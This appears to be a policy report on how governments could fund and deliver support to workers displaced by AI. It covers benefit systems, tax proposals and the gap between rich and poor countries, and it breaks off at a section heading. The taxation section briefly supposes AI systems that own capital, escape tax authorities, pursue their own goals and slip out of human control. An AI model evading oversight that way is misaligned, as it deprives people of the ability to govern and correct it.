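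Even if the law covered a freelance illustrator and a bank clerk equally, the illustrator would be harder to pay. The clerk's employer reports wages every quarter, while the tax agency may not learn what the illustrator earned until the following year. Some employers also wrongly classify staff as contractors, which removes them from unemployment insurance and the wage records. Equitable Growth warns that data from these records therefore undercount the workers at risk. A government that relied on these data could fail to notice that freelancers were losing work and be unable to pay them.

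Migrants often fall outside the registers for legal reasons. INCLUDE (2020) points out that Togo's use of voter records excluded refugees and economic migrants. Novissi also excluded formal workers who had lost their income. For skilled migrants in the United States, a benefit that takes two months to arrive can come too late. A software developer on an H-1B visa who loses a job generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave.

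Digital applications exclude some people. Nearly a third of people in Togo have no mobile phone. Several people could apply from one phone, but most members of a small focus group needed help to register or collect their money. Webster and colleagues recommend an in-person option, though they note that nobody has measured how many people the phone requirement excluded.

### What governments have rebuilt since

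American unemployment insurance is still in poor condition. In June, GAO (2026) reported that the Labor Department had yet to carry out priority recommendations for the program, including better monitoring of state systems' performance. The program has been on GAO's high-risk list since 2022. Miller (2026), in *Improper payments rose to $183B in 2025*, reports that 14.9 percent of the program's spending in fiscal 2025 was improper, meaning it broke the rules or lacked the required paperwork. In the 18 years to 2021, the Labor Department's estimates of this share for the regular program were mostly between 9 and 13 percent.

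Some states are replacing their computer systems, but slowly. Wisconsin passed a law on this in 2021, and the Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development's *2021 Wisconsin Act 4 Quarterly Report* (2026) was still reporting progress in April 2026. The Century Foundation's *Our Unemployment System Needs Modernizing* argues that the federal government's retreat from modernization will leave many states with unfinished upgrades. Fortune (2026) reported in March that payment delays continued.

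Repairs tend to stop when a crisis ends. *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026), from the workers' rights advocacy group NELP, notes that a bipartisan commission recommended fixes in 1980 and another made similar findings in 1996. Because mass job losses have not occurred so far, Congress has time to act but lacks the pressure to do so.

Brazil and Togo kept more of what they built. Brazil's emergency aid left tens of millions of people with digital accounts, and its central bank launched a free instant-payment system, Pix, in November 2020. Brazil began using a rebuilt welfare register in March 2025. Togo started a new program in December 2025 that pays eligible households 25,000 CFA francs, about $45, by mobile money. Togo First's *After Lomé Launch, Togo Expands Cash Transfers Nationwide* (2025) reports that officials had identified more than 150,000 beneficiaries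 in one northern region. Both countries can now reach poor households faster than in early 2020, but neither has shown that it could replace a professional's salary.

### Whether AI would speed up payments

AI could shorten several of the six steps by reading documents, answering routine questions and flagging suspicious claims. *The Impact of AI and Future-Proofing the Economy* (2026), an IMF note for EU finance ministers, predicts that AI will speed up routine processes and help direct spending to the right people. The note adds that lasting gains require digital infrastructure, capable institutions, data protection and human oversight.

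When Togo extended Novissi to rural areas, it worked with the nonprofit GiveDirectly and used AI to estimate people's poverty from satellite, survey and phone data. The expansion reached 57,000 people, according to the World Bank's *Prioritizing the Poorest and Most Vulnerable in West Africa* (2021). In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022), Emily Aiken and colleagues found that the method wrongly excluded 4 to 21 percent fewer people than choosing recipients by area, but 9 to 35 percent more than a complete social register would have. AI therefore only partly made up for the lack of a register. The method would also suit an AI shock poorly, because a newly laid-off accountant's phone records would still look like those of someone well paid.

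The share of claims that AI can settle without staff limits how many employees it can replace. If software settles 80 percent of claims alone, an agency can process five times as many with the same staff. To handle the tenfold surge of 2020, the software would have to settle 90 percent. The actual gain would be smaller because the claims left for people would be the most difficult.

Mistakes also create work. If software wrongly refused 1 percent of 16 million claims, someone would have to hear appeals from 160,000 people. Between 2013 and 2015, an automated system in Michigan accused unemployment claimants of fraud. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of the system's decisions and found that 93 percent were wrong. That system was far cruder than current AI, but a better model could still do harm if it used outdated records and nobody checked its refusals.

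Detecting much of the pandemic fraud required no advanced technology. The Labor Department's inspector general found more than $16 billion in suspicious payments by looking for Social Security numbers that belonged to dead people or federal prisoners, appeared in claims in several states, or were used with suspicious email accounts. Getting the data was harder, because the department at first maintained that it could not make states share claims records for audits, and the inspector general had to subpoena every state. By the time the department told states to hand over the records, in August 2021, the states had already drawn more than 90 percent of the money.

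## New sources of public revenue

Even a payment system that reaches everyone needs a lasting source of money. In the illustrative shock, lost taxes and support for displaced workers together cost 3.5 to 4.4 percent of GDP a year, which a government can borrow for a few years but not indefinitely. Proposals for raising this money range from a tax on robots to a public fund that owns shares in AI companies, but some of the best known would raise very little.

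### From taxing wages to taxing spending

The fullest theory comes from *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), which divides the transition into two stages. In the first, AI displaces labor but people still consume most of what the economy produces, and in the second, AI systems use much of the output. A shorter summary, *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), discloses that Korinek held an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council and states that the company had no input. Korinek later co-wrote the Anthropic Institute's economic scenarios. Korinek and Lockwood's advice not to tax chips and data centers for now suits AI companies, though it follows from tax theory of the 1970s.

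Standard tax theory depends on separating normal returns from economic rent. If investors need a 6 percent return to build a data center, that 6 percent is the normal return, and taxing it means some data centers never get built. If the data center earns 20 percent, the other 14 points are rent, and investors would have built it without them. Under the theory, governments should therefore tax rents heavily where possible, leave normal returns untaxed, and raise most revenue from wages and spending.

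As labor's share of income falls, so does the most that wage taxes can raise:

maximum labor tax revenue as a share of output = labor share ÷ (1 + responsiveness × labor share)

Responsiveness is the percentage by which people work less when their take-home pay falls by 1 percent. If it is 0.5, the most that labor taxes can raise is 44 percent of output at today's American labor share of 57 percent, 18 percent at a labor share of 20 percent, and 5 percent at a labor share of 5 percent. The United States now collects about 15 percent of GDP from labor. If it kept collecting that much, it would not reach the maximum until the labor share fell to about 16 percent and the tax rate on wages rose to 93 percent. A government would look for other revenue long before then, but in the illustrative shock the United States would still be far from the maximum.

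Korinek and Lockwood propose that consumption taxes become the main source of public revenue. A consumption tax with a constant rate is equivalent to a tax on wages and existing wealth. With a 25 percent tax on purchases, someone who earns $100 and someone who already owns $100 can each buy goods worth $80, as if the government had taken 20 percent of both the wages and the wealth. People who live on capital therefore also pay the tax. It leaves the reward for saving unchanged, because the rate is the same whether people spend now or in ten years.

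If the government returns the revenue from a consumption tax in equal payments, the system is progressive, like a basic income funded by a flat tax. Retirees lose when the tax is introduced, because many of them already paid income tax on the money they saved and would pay tax again when they spend it.

Replacing every American tax with a tax on all consumption would require a rate of about 37.5 percent. At high rates, side effects that economists now treat as minor become serious, because the economic damage from a tax grows roughly with the square of the rate. Raising the rate from 10 to 20 percent roughly quadruples the damage. These side effects include some sellers not reporting sales and some households doing for themselves what they used to buy.

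A uniform consumption tax raises the price of a dishwasher but doesn't tax the time people spend washing dishes by hand, so it encourages them to wash by hand. A higher rate on goods that people use in time-consuming activities would partly correct this. Governments could also tax digital services, which they can monitor easily, at a higher rate than goods with an active black market. If evasion prevents governments from raising the consumption tax enough, Korinek and Lockwood accept some tax on normal returns as a second-best way to redistribute.

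### When AI systems absorb the output

A consumption tax raises little revenue if little of the economy's output is consumed. Korinek and Lockwood imagine AI systems that own all the capital and reinvest most of what they produce in more data centers and power plants. The same could happen if a few people owned the capital and were so rich that they had little left to buy. The government would then have to tax the growing stock of capital itself, and people would live on the proceeds.

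The question resembles how much timber to cut from a growing forest. Cutting more gives people more now and leaves less to grow. In the simplest version, the best yearly rate is:

tax rate = 1 − β

Here β is the weight people give to next year's well-being compared with this year's. If next year counts 96 percent as much, the rate is 4 percent. A more patient society with a β of 0.99 would set a rate of 1 percent. The tax applies to the whole stock after the year's growth, so a 4 percent rate takes far more than 4 percent of the year's income.

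Suppose AI systems own capital worth 100, which grows by 20 percent a year before tax. The table shows how much people would receive at four tax rates.

| Yearly tax rate | Year 1 | Year 10 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.8 | 17 | 291 |
| 11% | 13.2 | 24 | 89 |
| 16.7%, which takes all the growth | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 25% | 30 | 12 | 1.4 |

The growth rate does not appear in the formula because two effects cancel out. Faster growth makes waiting more rewarding, but it also makes future people richer, so they need the money less. The effects cancel only under a particular assumption about how much an extra dollar is worth to someone rich. With a more realistic assumption, Korinek and Lockwood estimate that the best tax rate is about 11 percent when capital grows this fast. For the first 14 years, people would then receive more than under the 4 percent tax.

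Existing corporate tax could provide the legal basis for such a levy, since it already applies to non-human entities. But companies can deduct depreciation and interest, which roughly exempts their normal return, and the levy would have to tax that return. The calculation also assumes that the AI systems do not react by spending more on their own goals or moving beyond the tax authority's reach.

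### Weinzierl's objections

Matthew Weinzierl of Harvard Business School, commenting on a draft of the paper in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), considers the proposed taxes less novel than they appear. Most rich countries already have a VAT, and the American income tax exempts so much saving that for most households it resembles a tax on consumption. In the published paper, Korinek and Lockwood credit Weinzierl for a passage conceding that current tax systems are fairly well placed.

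Weinzierl also expects the necessary consumption tax rates to be low if AI creates abundance. That is true only if public spending grows more slowly than the economy. The same assumption produced much of the debt reduction in Dynan and colleagues' projections.

The larger disagreement is about how to support displaced workers. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the government can redistribute only by giving everyone the same payment. Weinzierl doubts that this would help a society stay healthy when most people no longer work, and suggests negative tax rates instead. At a rate of minus 50 percent, somebody who earned $10,000 teaching music would receive another $5,000. Korinek and Lockwood reply that tying support to work makes sense only if work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to work, such as structure in their day or political stability. Most participants in the experiment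 with Rohingya refugees seemed well aware of such benefits, since they were willing to work without pay.

Weinzierl argues that standard theory leaves out one purpose of capital taxes. Almost every country taxes dividends and corporate profits, although theory advises against taxing normal returns, perhaps because people would not accept an economic system in which the biggest winners paid no tax. This case for taxing capital would be even stronger if a few owners of AI held most of the wealth.

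Weinzierl is most skeptical about taxing AI systems that humans no longer control. Systems that owned the economy would have little reason to let humans tax them. The harvesting formula is therefore useful mainly when people or governments still control the AI. A government that expected to lose control would need to address that risk before choosing a tax rate.

### What the proposals could raise

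The table applies simple examples to a $30 trillion economy. AI spending and the size of the rents are assumptions, and none of the figures account for tax avoidance.

| Proposal and example | Extra revenue a year, % of GDP | Who bears most of the cost | Main way to avoid it | When the money arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots: $10,000 a year for each industrial robot | 0.01 | Manufacturers and their customers | Automate with software, or abroad | Within a year or two |
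| Compute: 10% on $500 billion of chips and data centers | 0.2 | AI companies and their customers | Build in another country | Quickly, while construction lasts |
| Tokens: 10% on $100 billion of household AI use | 0.03 | Users | Run a free model at home | Within a year or two |
| Consumption: 10% on half of household spending | 3.3 | Consumers, including retirees | Unreported sales | Within weeks if a VAT exists, otherwise years |
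| Capital income: average rate up from 15 to 22% | 3.4 | Shareholders and other savers | Move profits abroad, or delay selling assets | From one year to decades |
| Rents: rate up from 15 to 50% on rents equal to half the displaced wages | 1.0 | Owners of dominant companies | Disguise rent as a cost | After companies recover their investment |
| Public fund: 3% paid out from a fund worth 5% of GDP | 0.15 | Whoever pays into it | None once it owns the shares | Years after the first deposits |
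| Windfall clause: 20% of profits above $1.2 trillion | 0 at first | Shareholders of the company | Change the company's structure | Only after enormous profits |

Only two of these could pay for most of the illustrative shock on their own, and both are broader versions of taxes that governments already collect.

### Robots, compute and tokens

A robot tax would miss most of the automation that AI makes possible, because it would not apply to software that replaces workers such as claims handlers. American factories had about 380,000 industrial robots in 2023, so even a tax of $10,000 a year on each would raise less than $4 billion. The law would also have to distinguish robots from other machines, and manufacturers would design their machines to fall outside the definition.

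Advanced chips are relatively easy to count, since few companies make them and data centers are hard to hide. Kevin O'Neil, in *The Case for Taxing AI* (Kritik Bakis, 2025), considers energy, chips or compute time the most practical things to tax. But a developer could build its next data center in a country without such a tax and sell to the same customers over the internet. Korinek and Lockwood compare the tax to one on steel during the Industrial Revolution, because it would raise costs for every industry that used AI.

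A token is a fragment of text, about three quarters of an English word on average, and AI developers often charge by the token. Korinek and Lockwood would tax tokens only when consumers buy them. If businesses paid too, the tax would build up along the supply chain. A software company would pay it on AI-written code, a bank would pay it on AI work that used the software, and customers would pay it again when they used the bank's chatbot.

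Tokens are also a poor unit to tax. A fee of $1 per million tokens adds 10 percent to the cost of a service priced at $10 per million, but doubles the cost if the price falls to $1. Developers also choose how to divide text into tokens, so they could pay less tax by making each token longer. A tax on the sales price avoids both problems, and consumers already pay such a tax where a VAT covers digital services.

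Growiec and colleagues think a token tax, which is a tax on AI services, could be useful in the short run. Because a few companies own the leading models, taxing their services and redistributing the revenue would reduce inequality even more than taxing capital in general. But they expect this benefit to fade as more income goes to the owners of computers and robots, since a token tax would then apply to a shrinking share of the economy and a tax on capital, including compute, to a growing one. On their account, compute taxes become more useful as the transition advances, which fits Korinek and Lockwood's view that these taxes belong mainly to its second stage.

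### Corporate profits, capital gains and rents

Taxes on profits start from a much larger base. The Congressional Budget Office has estimated that each extra percentage point on the federal corporate rate raises about $14 billion a year. Recovering the $190 billion the treasury loses in the profit case would take about 14 points, returning the rate to its pre-2018 level of 35 percent. A smaller increase would be enough if most of the displaced wages became taxable corporate profit. A higher rate would not work well in the price case, which leaves few new profits to tax.

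Companies can avoid a tax on AI profits by moving the profits to countries with lower rates. These profits are especially easy to move because they come largely from software and patents, which a company can assign to a foreign subsidiary. Anadolu Agency's *IMF warns debt-financed tax cuts increase global interest rates* (2026) reports IMF research showing that multinationals also relocate investment to reduce their tax. Global minimum taxes can limit this only if enough countries apply them.

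Capital gains taxes raise money slowly. A founder whose shares gain $10 billion owes no tax on the gain until selling the shares, and can borrow against them in the meantime. Under American law, heirs who later sell the shares owe no tax on gains made before the founder's death. Taxable accounts also hold only about a quarter of American corporate stock, and retirement funds, nonprofits and foreigners own most of the rest.

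A tax on rents would do the least economic damage. One design lets a company deduct all its investment immediately but no interest, which in effect makes the government a partner. At a 30 percent rate, the government bears 30 percent of the cost and receives 30 percent of the proceeds. If a $100 million project returns only enough to justify the investment, the government breaks even. If the returns have a present value of $300 million, the government gains $60 million.

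*IMF research shows better tax system design can raise revenue, growth* (Lawder, 2026) reports that ordinary corporate taxes raise the cost of capital by 15 to 20 percent on average. The IMF estimates that switching to immediate deductions for investment while still taxing rents would eventually enlarge the capital stock in advanced economies by 6.4 percent. Current American rules go too far because companies can often deduct both the cost of equipment immediately and the interest on the loan that paid for it, which can turn the tax on a debt-financed machine into a subsidy.

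This design brings in money late. During an investment boom, companies deduct more than they earn, and the government has to refund part of their losses or let them carry the losses forward.

Rents are also hard to recognize. Suppose ten laboratories each invest $10 billion, nine fail and one earns $100 billion. The ten together only broke even, though the winner seems to have made an enormous excess profit. A 90 percent tax on the winner, with no refunds for the losers, would have made the whole effort a bad investment.

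Norway taxes petroleum profits at 78 percent, but lets companies deduct investment quickly and refunds the tax value of their losses. Unlike an AI company's profits, an oil field cannot be moved to a low-tax country such as Ireland. The nearest equivalents in an AI economy are land, radio spectrum and rare mineral deposits, which Korinek and Lockwood suggest taxing more heavily. Price and Suresh leave open more drastic responses, including special taxes and nationalization, if a few firms make windfall profits.

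### Why a fund has to exist before the shock

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned pool of investments. It can give the public part of AI's profits without a tax on each company, and its income rises automatically with those profits. Korinek and Lockwood describe this as insurance. If AI falls short of expectations, the fund earns little, but the government also has fewer displaced workers to support.

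To use AI-related shares as insurance, a government has to buy them before the transition. Suppose it invests 1 percent of GDP a year in them for five years, and their value triples when the transition begins. Its holdings would rise from 5 to 15 percent of GDP, and the $3 trillion gain would replace half the wages of everyone displaced in the illustrative shock for about three and a half years. A government that waited until the transition was obvious would pay triple the price and miss that gain.

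A fund that paid for support out of its yearly returns would need to be far larger. Norway's guideline is to spend about 3 percent of its fund each year. At that rate, paying 2.9 percent of GDP would take a fund worth almost a year of GDP. Norway made its first deposit in 1996 and now has about $2 trillion for 5.6 million people, thanks to oil revenue that most countries lack. A country already running deficits would have to borrow to buy the shares, and would lose money if the shares returned less than the interest on the debt.

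Public ownership of shares in AI companies fails as insurance if the gains from AI go to customers through lower prices. The shares do not rise in that case, which is when the government most needs the money. A consumption tax is more useful then because the government can raise revenue from the customers who have gained. Dynan and colleagues stress the value of policies that work in several scenarios, which is a good reason to combine a broad consumption tax with some public ownership of capital.

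Universal basic capital gives the shares to individuals instead. Growiec and colleagues favor this approach but would forbid people to sell or accumulate the shares, since ownership would otherwise soon become concentrated again. To stop companies from moving abroad to avoid contributing shares, one proposal they discuss would base each company's contribution on its sales within the country.

### OpenAI's fund and windfall clauses

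OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund and taxes on automated labor in an April 2026 paper. The government would manage the fund, and AI companies would provide part of the initial money (The Next Web, 2026). The fund would pay citizens directly, and OpenAI also suggested higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings (The Decoder). OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory." By August, the company had awarded grants to 14 independent projects to test and develop them (OpenAI, *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026).

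OpenAI has a financial interest in how such a fund is designed. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, notes that the proposals appeared as the company faced growing competition and an upcoming stock market listing. A fund could also make regulation harder, because if every citizen received a check that depended on AI companies' profits, a rule that reduced those profits would cost voters money. The proposal is still notable because in it OpenAI accepts higher taxes on its own investors.

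A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away part of any extraordinary profit. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) develops the idea. Promising early costs a company little in expectation because such profits seem unlikely. In the table's example, a company that earned $500 billion a year would owe nothing, and one that earned $2 trillion would owe $160 billion. The clause could therefore matter a great deal after a full transition but would not help with the illustrative shock.

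OpenAI's history shows how weak a voluntary promise can be. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. It removed the cap in its 2025 restructuring, which left the nonprofit with about a quarter of the company's shares. A windfall clause would be more dependable if it were a contract that outsiders could enforce in court.

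### Whether taxes should slow automation

The IMF does not want a special tax on AI. It does want tax systems to adapt because AI could shrink taxable income, as Mann (2026) reported in November in *IMF Wants Tax Systems Ready for AI Age*. Georgieva advises governments to ensure taxes do not "excessively favor or impede automation." In October, she called the risk a "slow-moving tsunami," according to The Irish Times' *‘A slow-moving tsunami’* (2026).

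In *Can Siri and Alexa Pay Taxes?*, IMF economists Hebous and Klemm (2026) argue against taxing AI, mainly because people ultimately bear the burden of any such tax through higher prices, lower wages or lower returns. They recommend taxing the rents of the digital economy instead.

Others see slower automation as a benefit. Participants in a forum at the IMF and World Bank meetings in Bangkok in October discussed taxes on computing power, energy and AI subscriptions. According to the Thai news site Bangkokbiznews, they debated using taxes to slow the replacement of workers, which could protect jobs but would delay gains in productivity and wages. If the illustrative shock took four years instead of two, its pace would fall from 5 to 2.5 percent of the wage bill a year, roughly the rate at which workers retire.

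A moderate tax on AI would probably do little to slow a rapid transition in which AI is much cheaper than people, because it blocks only automation that brings small savings. Suppose a worker costs $100,000 a year and AI could do the same job for $90,000. A 15 percent tax raises the cost of the AI to $103,500, so the employer keeps the worker and society gives up a saving of only $10,000. If the AI costs $20,000, the tax raises this to $23,000 and the employer still switches. Preventing that switch would take a tax of at least 400 percent.

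Taxes could also influence which technologies companies develop. Korinek and Lockwood cite work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that supports taxing technologies that replace labor when it is costly to compensate the people who lose out, because the tax would lead companies to invest more in tools that make workers more productive. Such a tax stops working once labor has lost most of its value.

ITIF and other opponents of higher capital taxes warn that slower adoption would also reduce output and competitiveness. That risk is greatest for a country that acts alone, because its companies would compete with foreign firms using untaxed AI. A safer first step would be to remove existing tax advantages for machines. American employers pay 7.65 percent in payroll tax on most wages and nothing comparable on software. Wenger likewise favors reforms that raise demand for labor while making public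 revenue less dependent on wages.

### What governments have enacted

No national tax aimed at robots, compute or tokens appears to be in force as of December 2026. Greg Casar's proposal to tax AI companies and fund jobs is still a bill. But governments have enacted several measures that resemble these proposals.

| Proposal | Closest existing measure | How it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Robot tax | South Korea reduced its tax credit for automation equipment after 2017 | It cut a subsidy and did not tax robots |
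| Tax on AI services | VAT on digital subscriptions in the EU and elsewhere | Rates do not rise as AI displaces workers |
| Digital services tax | France introduced a 3% tax in 2019 and Britain a 2% tax in 2020 | They cover revenue from platforms such as online marketplaces, not AI as such |
| Tax on rents | Norway's petroleum tax | Oil companies cannot move the resource |
| Public wealth fund | Funds in Norway, Alaska and Singapore | Their money did not come from levies on AI companies |
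| Universal basic capital | A 2025 American law gives $1,000 in an investment account to each child born from 2025 to 2028 | Children generally cannot withdraw the money before they turn 18 |

Taxing foreign technology companies can strain relations with their home governments. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

Countries with a VAT could raise money fastest. In 2008 Britain changed its VAT rate a week after announcing the change. The United States has no federal VAT, and setting one up usually takes about two years after the law passes. If Congress waited for clear evidence of mass job displacement, the government would have to borrow through most of the early job losses before the new tax brought in any money.

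## Why the same shock would leave some countries' people unprotected

Rich countries can usually borrow while they set up new taxes. Many poorer governments pay much more to borrow, collect less revenue and run benefit programs that reach few people. If AI eliminated the same share of wages in Denmark and Malawi, most people who lost their jobs would receive some support in Denmark and nothing in Malawi.

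### Revenue, coverage, debt and informal work

The table compares countries grouped by income. The revenue and debt figures come from the IMF, and those for benefits and informal work come from the International Labour Organization (ILO), mainly its *World Social Protection Report 2024–26*. Informal workers, such as street traders and most small farmers, work outside the payroll tax and social insurance systems.

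| | Advanced or high-income | Emerging or middle-income | Low-income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government revenue in 2025, % of GDP | 36 | 26 | 15 |
| Public debt in 2025, % of GDP | 108 | 75 | 48 |
| Borrowing position | Mostly bonds in their own currencies | Varies widely | Half in debt distress or at high risk of it |
| People with at least one social benefit in 2023 | 86% | 71% in upper-middle, 32% in lower-middle | 10% |
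| Spending on social protection apart from health, % of GDP | 16 | 8.5 in upper-middle, 4.2 in lower-middle | 0.8 |
| Share of workers in informal jobs | 16% | 50% in upper-middle, 82% in lower-middle | 89% |

The IMF's low-income group includes Bangladesh, Kenya and Nigeria, which the ILO counts as lower-middle-income, so the figures in the low-income column cover two different but overlapping sets of countries.

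Taxes bring in less than total government revenue, which also includes fees, oil income and some grants. The IMF (2025) counted more than 70 developing countries that collect less than 15 percent of GDP in tax, the level it wants them to pass for growth to accelerate.

Informal work helps explain both the low revenue and the low coverage. A woman who sells vegetables at a market has no employer to withhold tax or report her pay, so the government collects little from her and has no record of the income she could lose.

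Interest is a large expense for low-income countries despite their low debt ratios. Their net interest, calculated by subtraction from the IMF's budget figures, was about 15 percent of government revenue in 2025, compared with 8 percent in emerging economies. Georgieva said in October that low-income countries must choose between public welfare and repaying expensive loans (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF chief urges countries to do more to curb debt*).

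The IMF's *Macroeconomic Developments and Prospects in Low-Income Countries* (2026) covers 70 countries that qualify for its cheapest loans. In nine of them, interest payments took more than a quarter of government revenue in 2025. Private lenders abroad now charge these governments higher rates and want repayment sooner, so many have turned to domestic banks, which usually charge even more. About 40 percent of their new domestic debt in 2025 was short-term. A government that relies on short-term debt has to find new lenders every few months, so it could run out of money early in a crisis.

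The ILO also estimates that low- and middle-income countries as a group would need to spend an extra 3.3 percent of GDP a year to give everyone basic health care and a minimum set of cash benefits. Low-income countries would need an extra 52 percent of GDP, more than three times everything their governments collect. Better budgeting could not close a gap that large, with or without AI, so how much protection their people get depends partly on help from abroad.

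### The same shock in two countries

Suppose the illustrative shock hits two countries where labor receives the same share of income. Replacing half the lost pay for a year costs 2.9 percent of GDP in each. One government collects 40 percent of GDP in revenue, as many European governments do, and the other collects 15 percent. The table shows the cost of supporting everyone who loses income, and the cost if support reaches only the share of people that benefits cover now.

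| | Revenue of 40% of GDP | Revenue of 15% of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Support for everyone, % of GDP | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Support for everyone, % of revenue | 7 | 19 |
| Share of people covered now | 86% | 10% |
| Support at current coverage, % of GDP | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Support at current coverage, % of revenue | 6 | 2 |
| Share of all lost pay replaced | 43% | 5% |

Full support would take 7 percent of revenue in the richer country, which would be painful but possible. In the poorer country it would take 19 percent, close to what many low-income governments spend on education and more than three times what they spend on all social protection apart from health.

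At current coverage, support costs the poorer country only 2 percent of revenue, because nine in ten of the people who lose income get nothing. They would have to sell livestock, take children out of school or borrow from relatives. A finance ministry that looked only at the budget might conclude that it had little to worry about, since the poorer country would seem to come through the shock more easily.

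The table probably overstates protection in both countries, because even a child allowance or a pension counts as coverage. Worldwide, only about one unemployed person in six receives an unemployment benefit.

Governments that are short of money can try to concentrate support on the people who need it most. In October, the IMF (2026) recommended that any relief from high energy prices be targeted and temporary. That advice is sensible for an energy shock, but a government can target only the people it can find, and a country whose support programs cover a tenth of its population has no information on most of the rest.

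Borrowing would widen the difference between the two countries. Five years of full support would add about 14 percent of GDP to the debt in each. If the richer country borrows at 4 percent, the extra interest takes 1.4 percent of its revenue. If the poorer one pays 10 percent, close to what Kenya paid on a dollar bond in 2025, the extra interest takes 9.5 percent. If the debt is in dollars and the local currency loses a fifth of its value against the dollar, repaying the debt would cost a quarter more in local currency.

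These calculations include self-employed people's earnings in labor income. If the shock hit only people on formal payrolls, it would cost the poorer country less, since formal wages make up a smaller part of its economy. But those workers pay most of its income tax and social contributions, and their spending supports many informal traders, who would lose income without being counted as displaced workers.

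### What happened in 2020

The pandemic showed how much governments at different income levels could spend when almost every country faced an emergency at once. Between 2019 and 2020, government spending as a share of GDP rose by 7.7 percentage points in advanced economies, 2.4 in emerging ones and 0.7 in low-income ones, calculated from IMF figures. Part of each increase came from economies shrinking, which made the same spending a larger share of GDP. In Nigeria and Bangladesh, spending fell slightly as a share of GDP.

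Deficits followed the same pattern, widening by 7.2 percent of GDP in advanced economies, 4.2 percent in emerging economies and 1.3 percent in low-income countries, according to the IMF's April 2026 figures. In emerging economies, falling revenue accounted for a large part of the increase, so deficits grew much more than support for households did. If a similar limit applied in an AI shock, the average low-income government could borrow less than half the 2.9 percent of GDP that full support would cost.

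In the United States, the poverty rate that counts taxes and benefits fell from about 12 percent in 2019 to 9 percent in 2020, even though millions of people lost their jobs in the pandemic. *Falling Living Standards during the COVID-19 Crisis*, by Dennis Egger, Edward Miguel and colleagues (2021), draws on 16 surveys covering more than 30,000 people in nine low- and middle-income countries, including Kenya, Nepal and Colombia. In the median survey, 68 percent of households had lost income. Government help was too small to make up for the loss, and many families were short of food three months into the crisis.

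The World Bank's *Poverty and Shared Prosperity 2022* estimated that government support offset the pandemic's entire effect on poverty in high-income countries, about half of it in upper-middle-income countries and barely a quarter in poorer ones.

The pandemic is an imperfect comparison for AI because lockdowns stopped informal work overnight, whereas AI would mostly affect office work at first, and the pandemic's job losses were largely temporary. Interest rates were also unusually low in 2020. A government that could barely borrow then would probably have more trouble now, because the average debt of low-income countries was about 10 percent of GDP higher in 2025 than in 2019.

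### The argument that poorer countries are less exposed

Poorer countries may face a smaller shock because more of their workers are in jobs such as farming and construction, which are less exposed to language models than accounting is. IMF economists Mauro Cazzaniga and colleagues estimated in *Gen-AI* (2024) that AI could substantially affect 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies, 40 percent in emerging economies and 26 percent in low-income countries. Within Europe, *The Impact of AI and Future-Proofing the Economy* puts exposure at 60 percent in advanced economies and 45 percent in emerging ones.

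AI endangers only some of the jobs exposed to it. According to the IMF figures that Melina gives, it endangers 33 percent of all jobs in advanced economies and 18 percent in low-income countries. Low-income countries are less exposed overall, but a larger share of their exposed jobs is endangered, about 70 percent compared with 55 percent in advanced economies.

In the two-country example, lower exposure would help the poorer country a good deal but wouldn't make up for its low revenue. If its shock were smaller in the same proportion as its share of jobs at risk, full support would cost 1.6 percent of GDP instead of 2.9. That is still 10 percent of its revenue, compared with 7 percent in the richer country. The burden would be equal only if the poorer country's shock were three eighths as large as the richer country's.

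Exposure estimates assume that office work will remain more exposed than physical work. If capable robots became cheap, countries with many factory and farm workers could become more exposed than countries with many office workers. The estimates also count jobs by where people work, so they don't capture differences in who benefits when those jobs disappear.

### Jobs that serve customers abroad

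The Philippines shows how AI adopted in one country could displace workers in another. Its call centers and back offices earned about $38 billion in 2024, or 8 percent of GDP, and employed about 1.8 million people. These workers answer phones, process insurance claims and keep accounts, mainly for foreign companies, and AI is already good at much of this work.

If an American insurer replaces American claims staff with software, its savings become profits that the United States can tax and use to help those workers. If it replaces a claims team in Manila instead, the savings still go to the insurer or its customers, but the workers who lost their pay live in the Philippines, whose government cannot tax the insurer or its customers.

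If the industry lost a quarter of its revenue, the Philippines would lose about $9.5 billion a year in foreign earnings, or 2 percent of GDP, and about 455,000 jobs. The government collects 20 percent of GDP in revenue, so at that average rate it would lose revenue worth about 0.4 percent of GDP. Paying half wages for a year to everyone laid off would cost another 0.3 percent if they had earned an average of 30,000 pesos (about $500) a month. The lost revenue and the payments together would raise the 2025 deficit from 4.0 to 4.7 percent of GDP.

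The Philippine government could probably afford that. However, its unemployment insurance pays half of a worker's insured salary for at most two months, so someone on 30,000 pesos a month would receive about one month's pay in total. The loss would also spread to people outside the industry, including the drivers who take night-shift workers home and the owners of nearby food stalls. Most of them have no unemployment insurance.

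If the whole industry disappeared, the lost revenue and half pay would cost almost 3 percent of GDP a year, roughly as much as full support for the illustrative shock. The country would also have to replace foreign currency worth 8 percent of GDP, or import less. The peso would probably fall, which would raise the price of imported food and fuel but make other Philippine exports cheaper.

The Philippines has less room to borrow in response to such a shock than it had before the pandemic. Its public debt rose from 37 percent of GDP in 2019 to 59 percent in 2025, according to the IMF. India faces the same risk in an industry that employs more than 5 million people, though they make up a smaller share of a much larger workforce.

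AI could also bring these countries new work. A Filipino accountant who uses AI might handle ten foreign clients instead of three, and companies may prefer a cheap worker with AI to an expensive one. This would protect total export earnings for some time, but not necessarily the number of jobs. Foreign demand would have to more than triple to keep the same number of accountants employed.

### Money from migrants and investors

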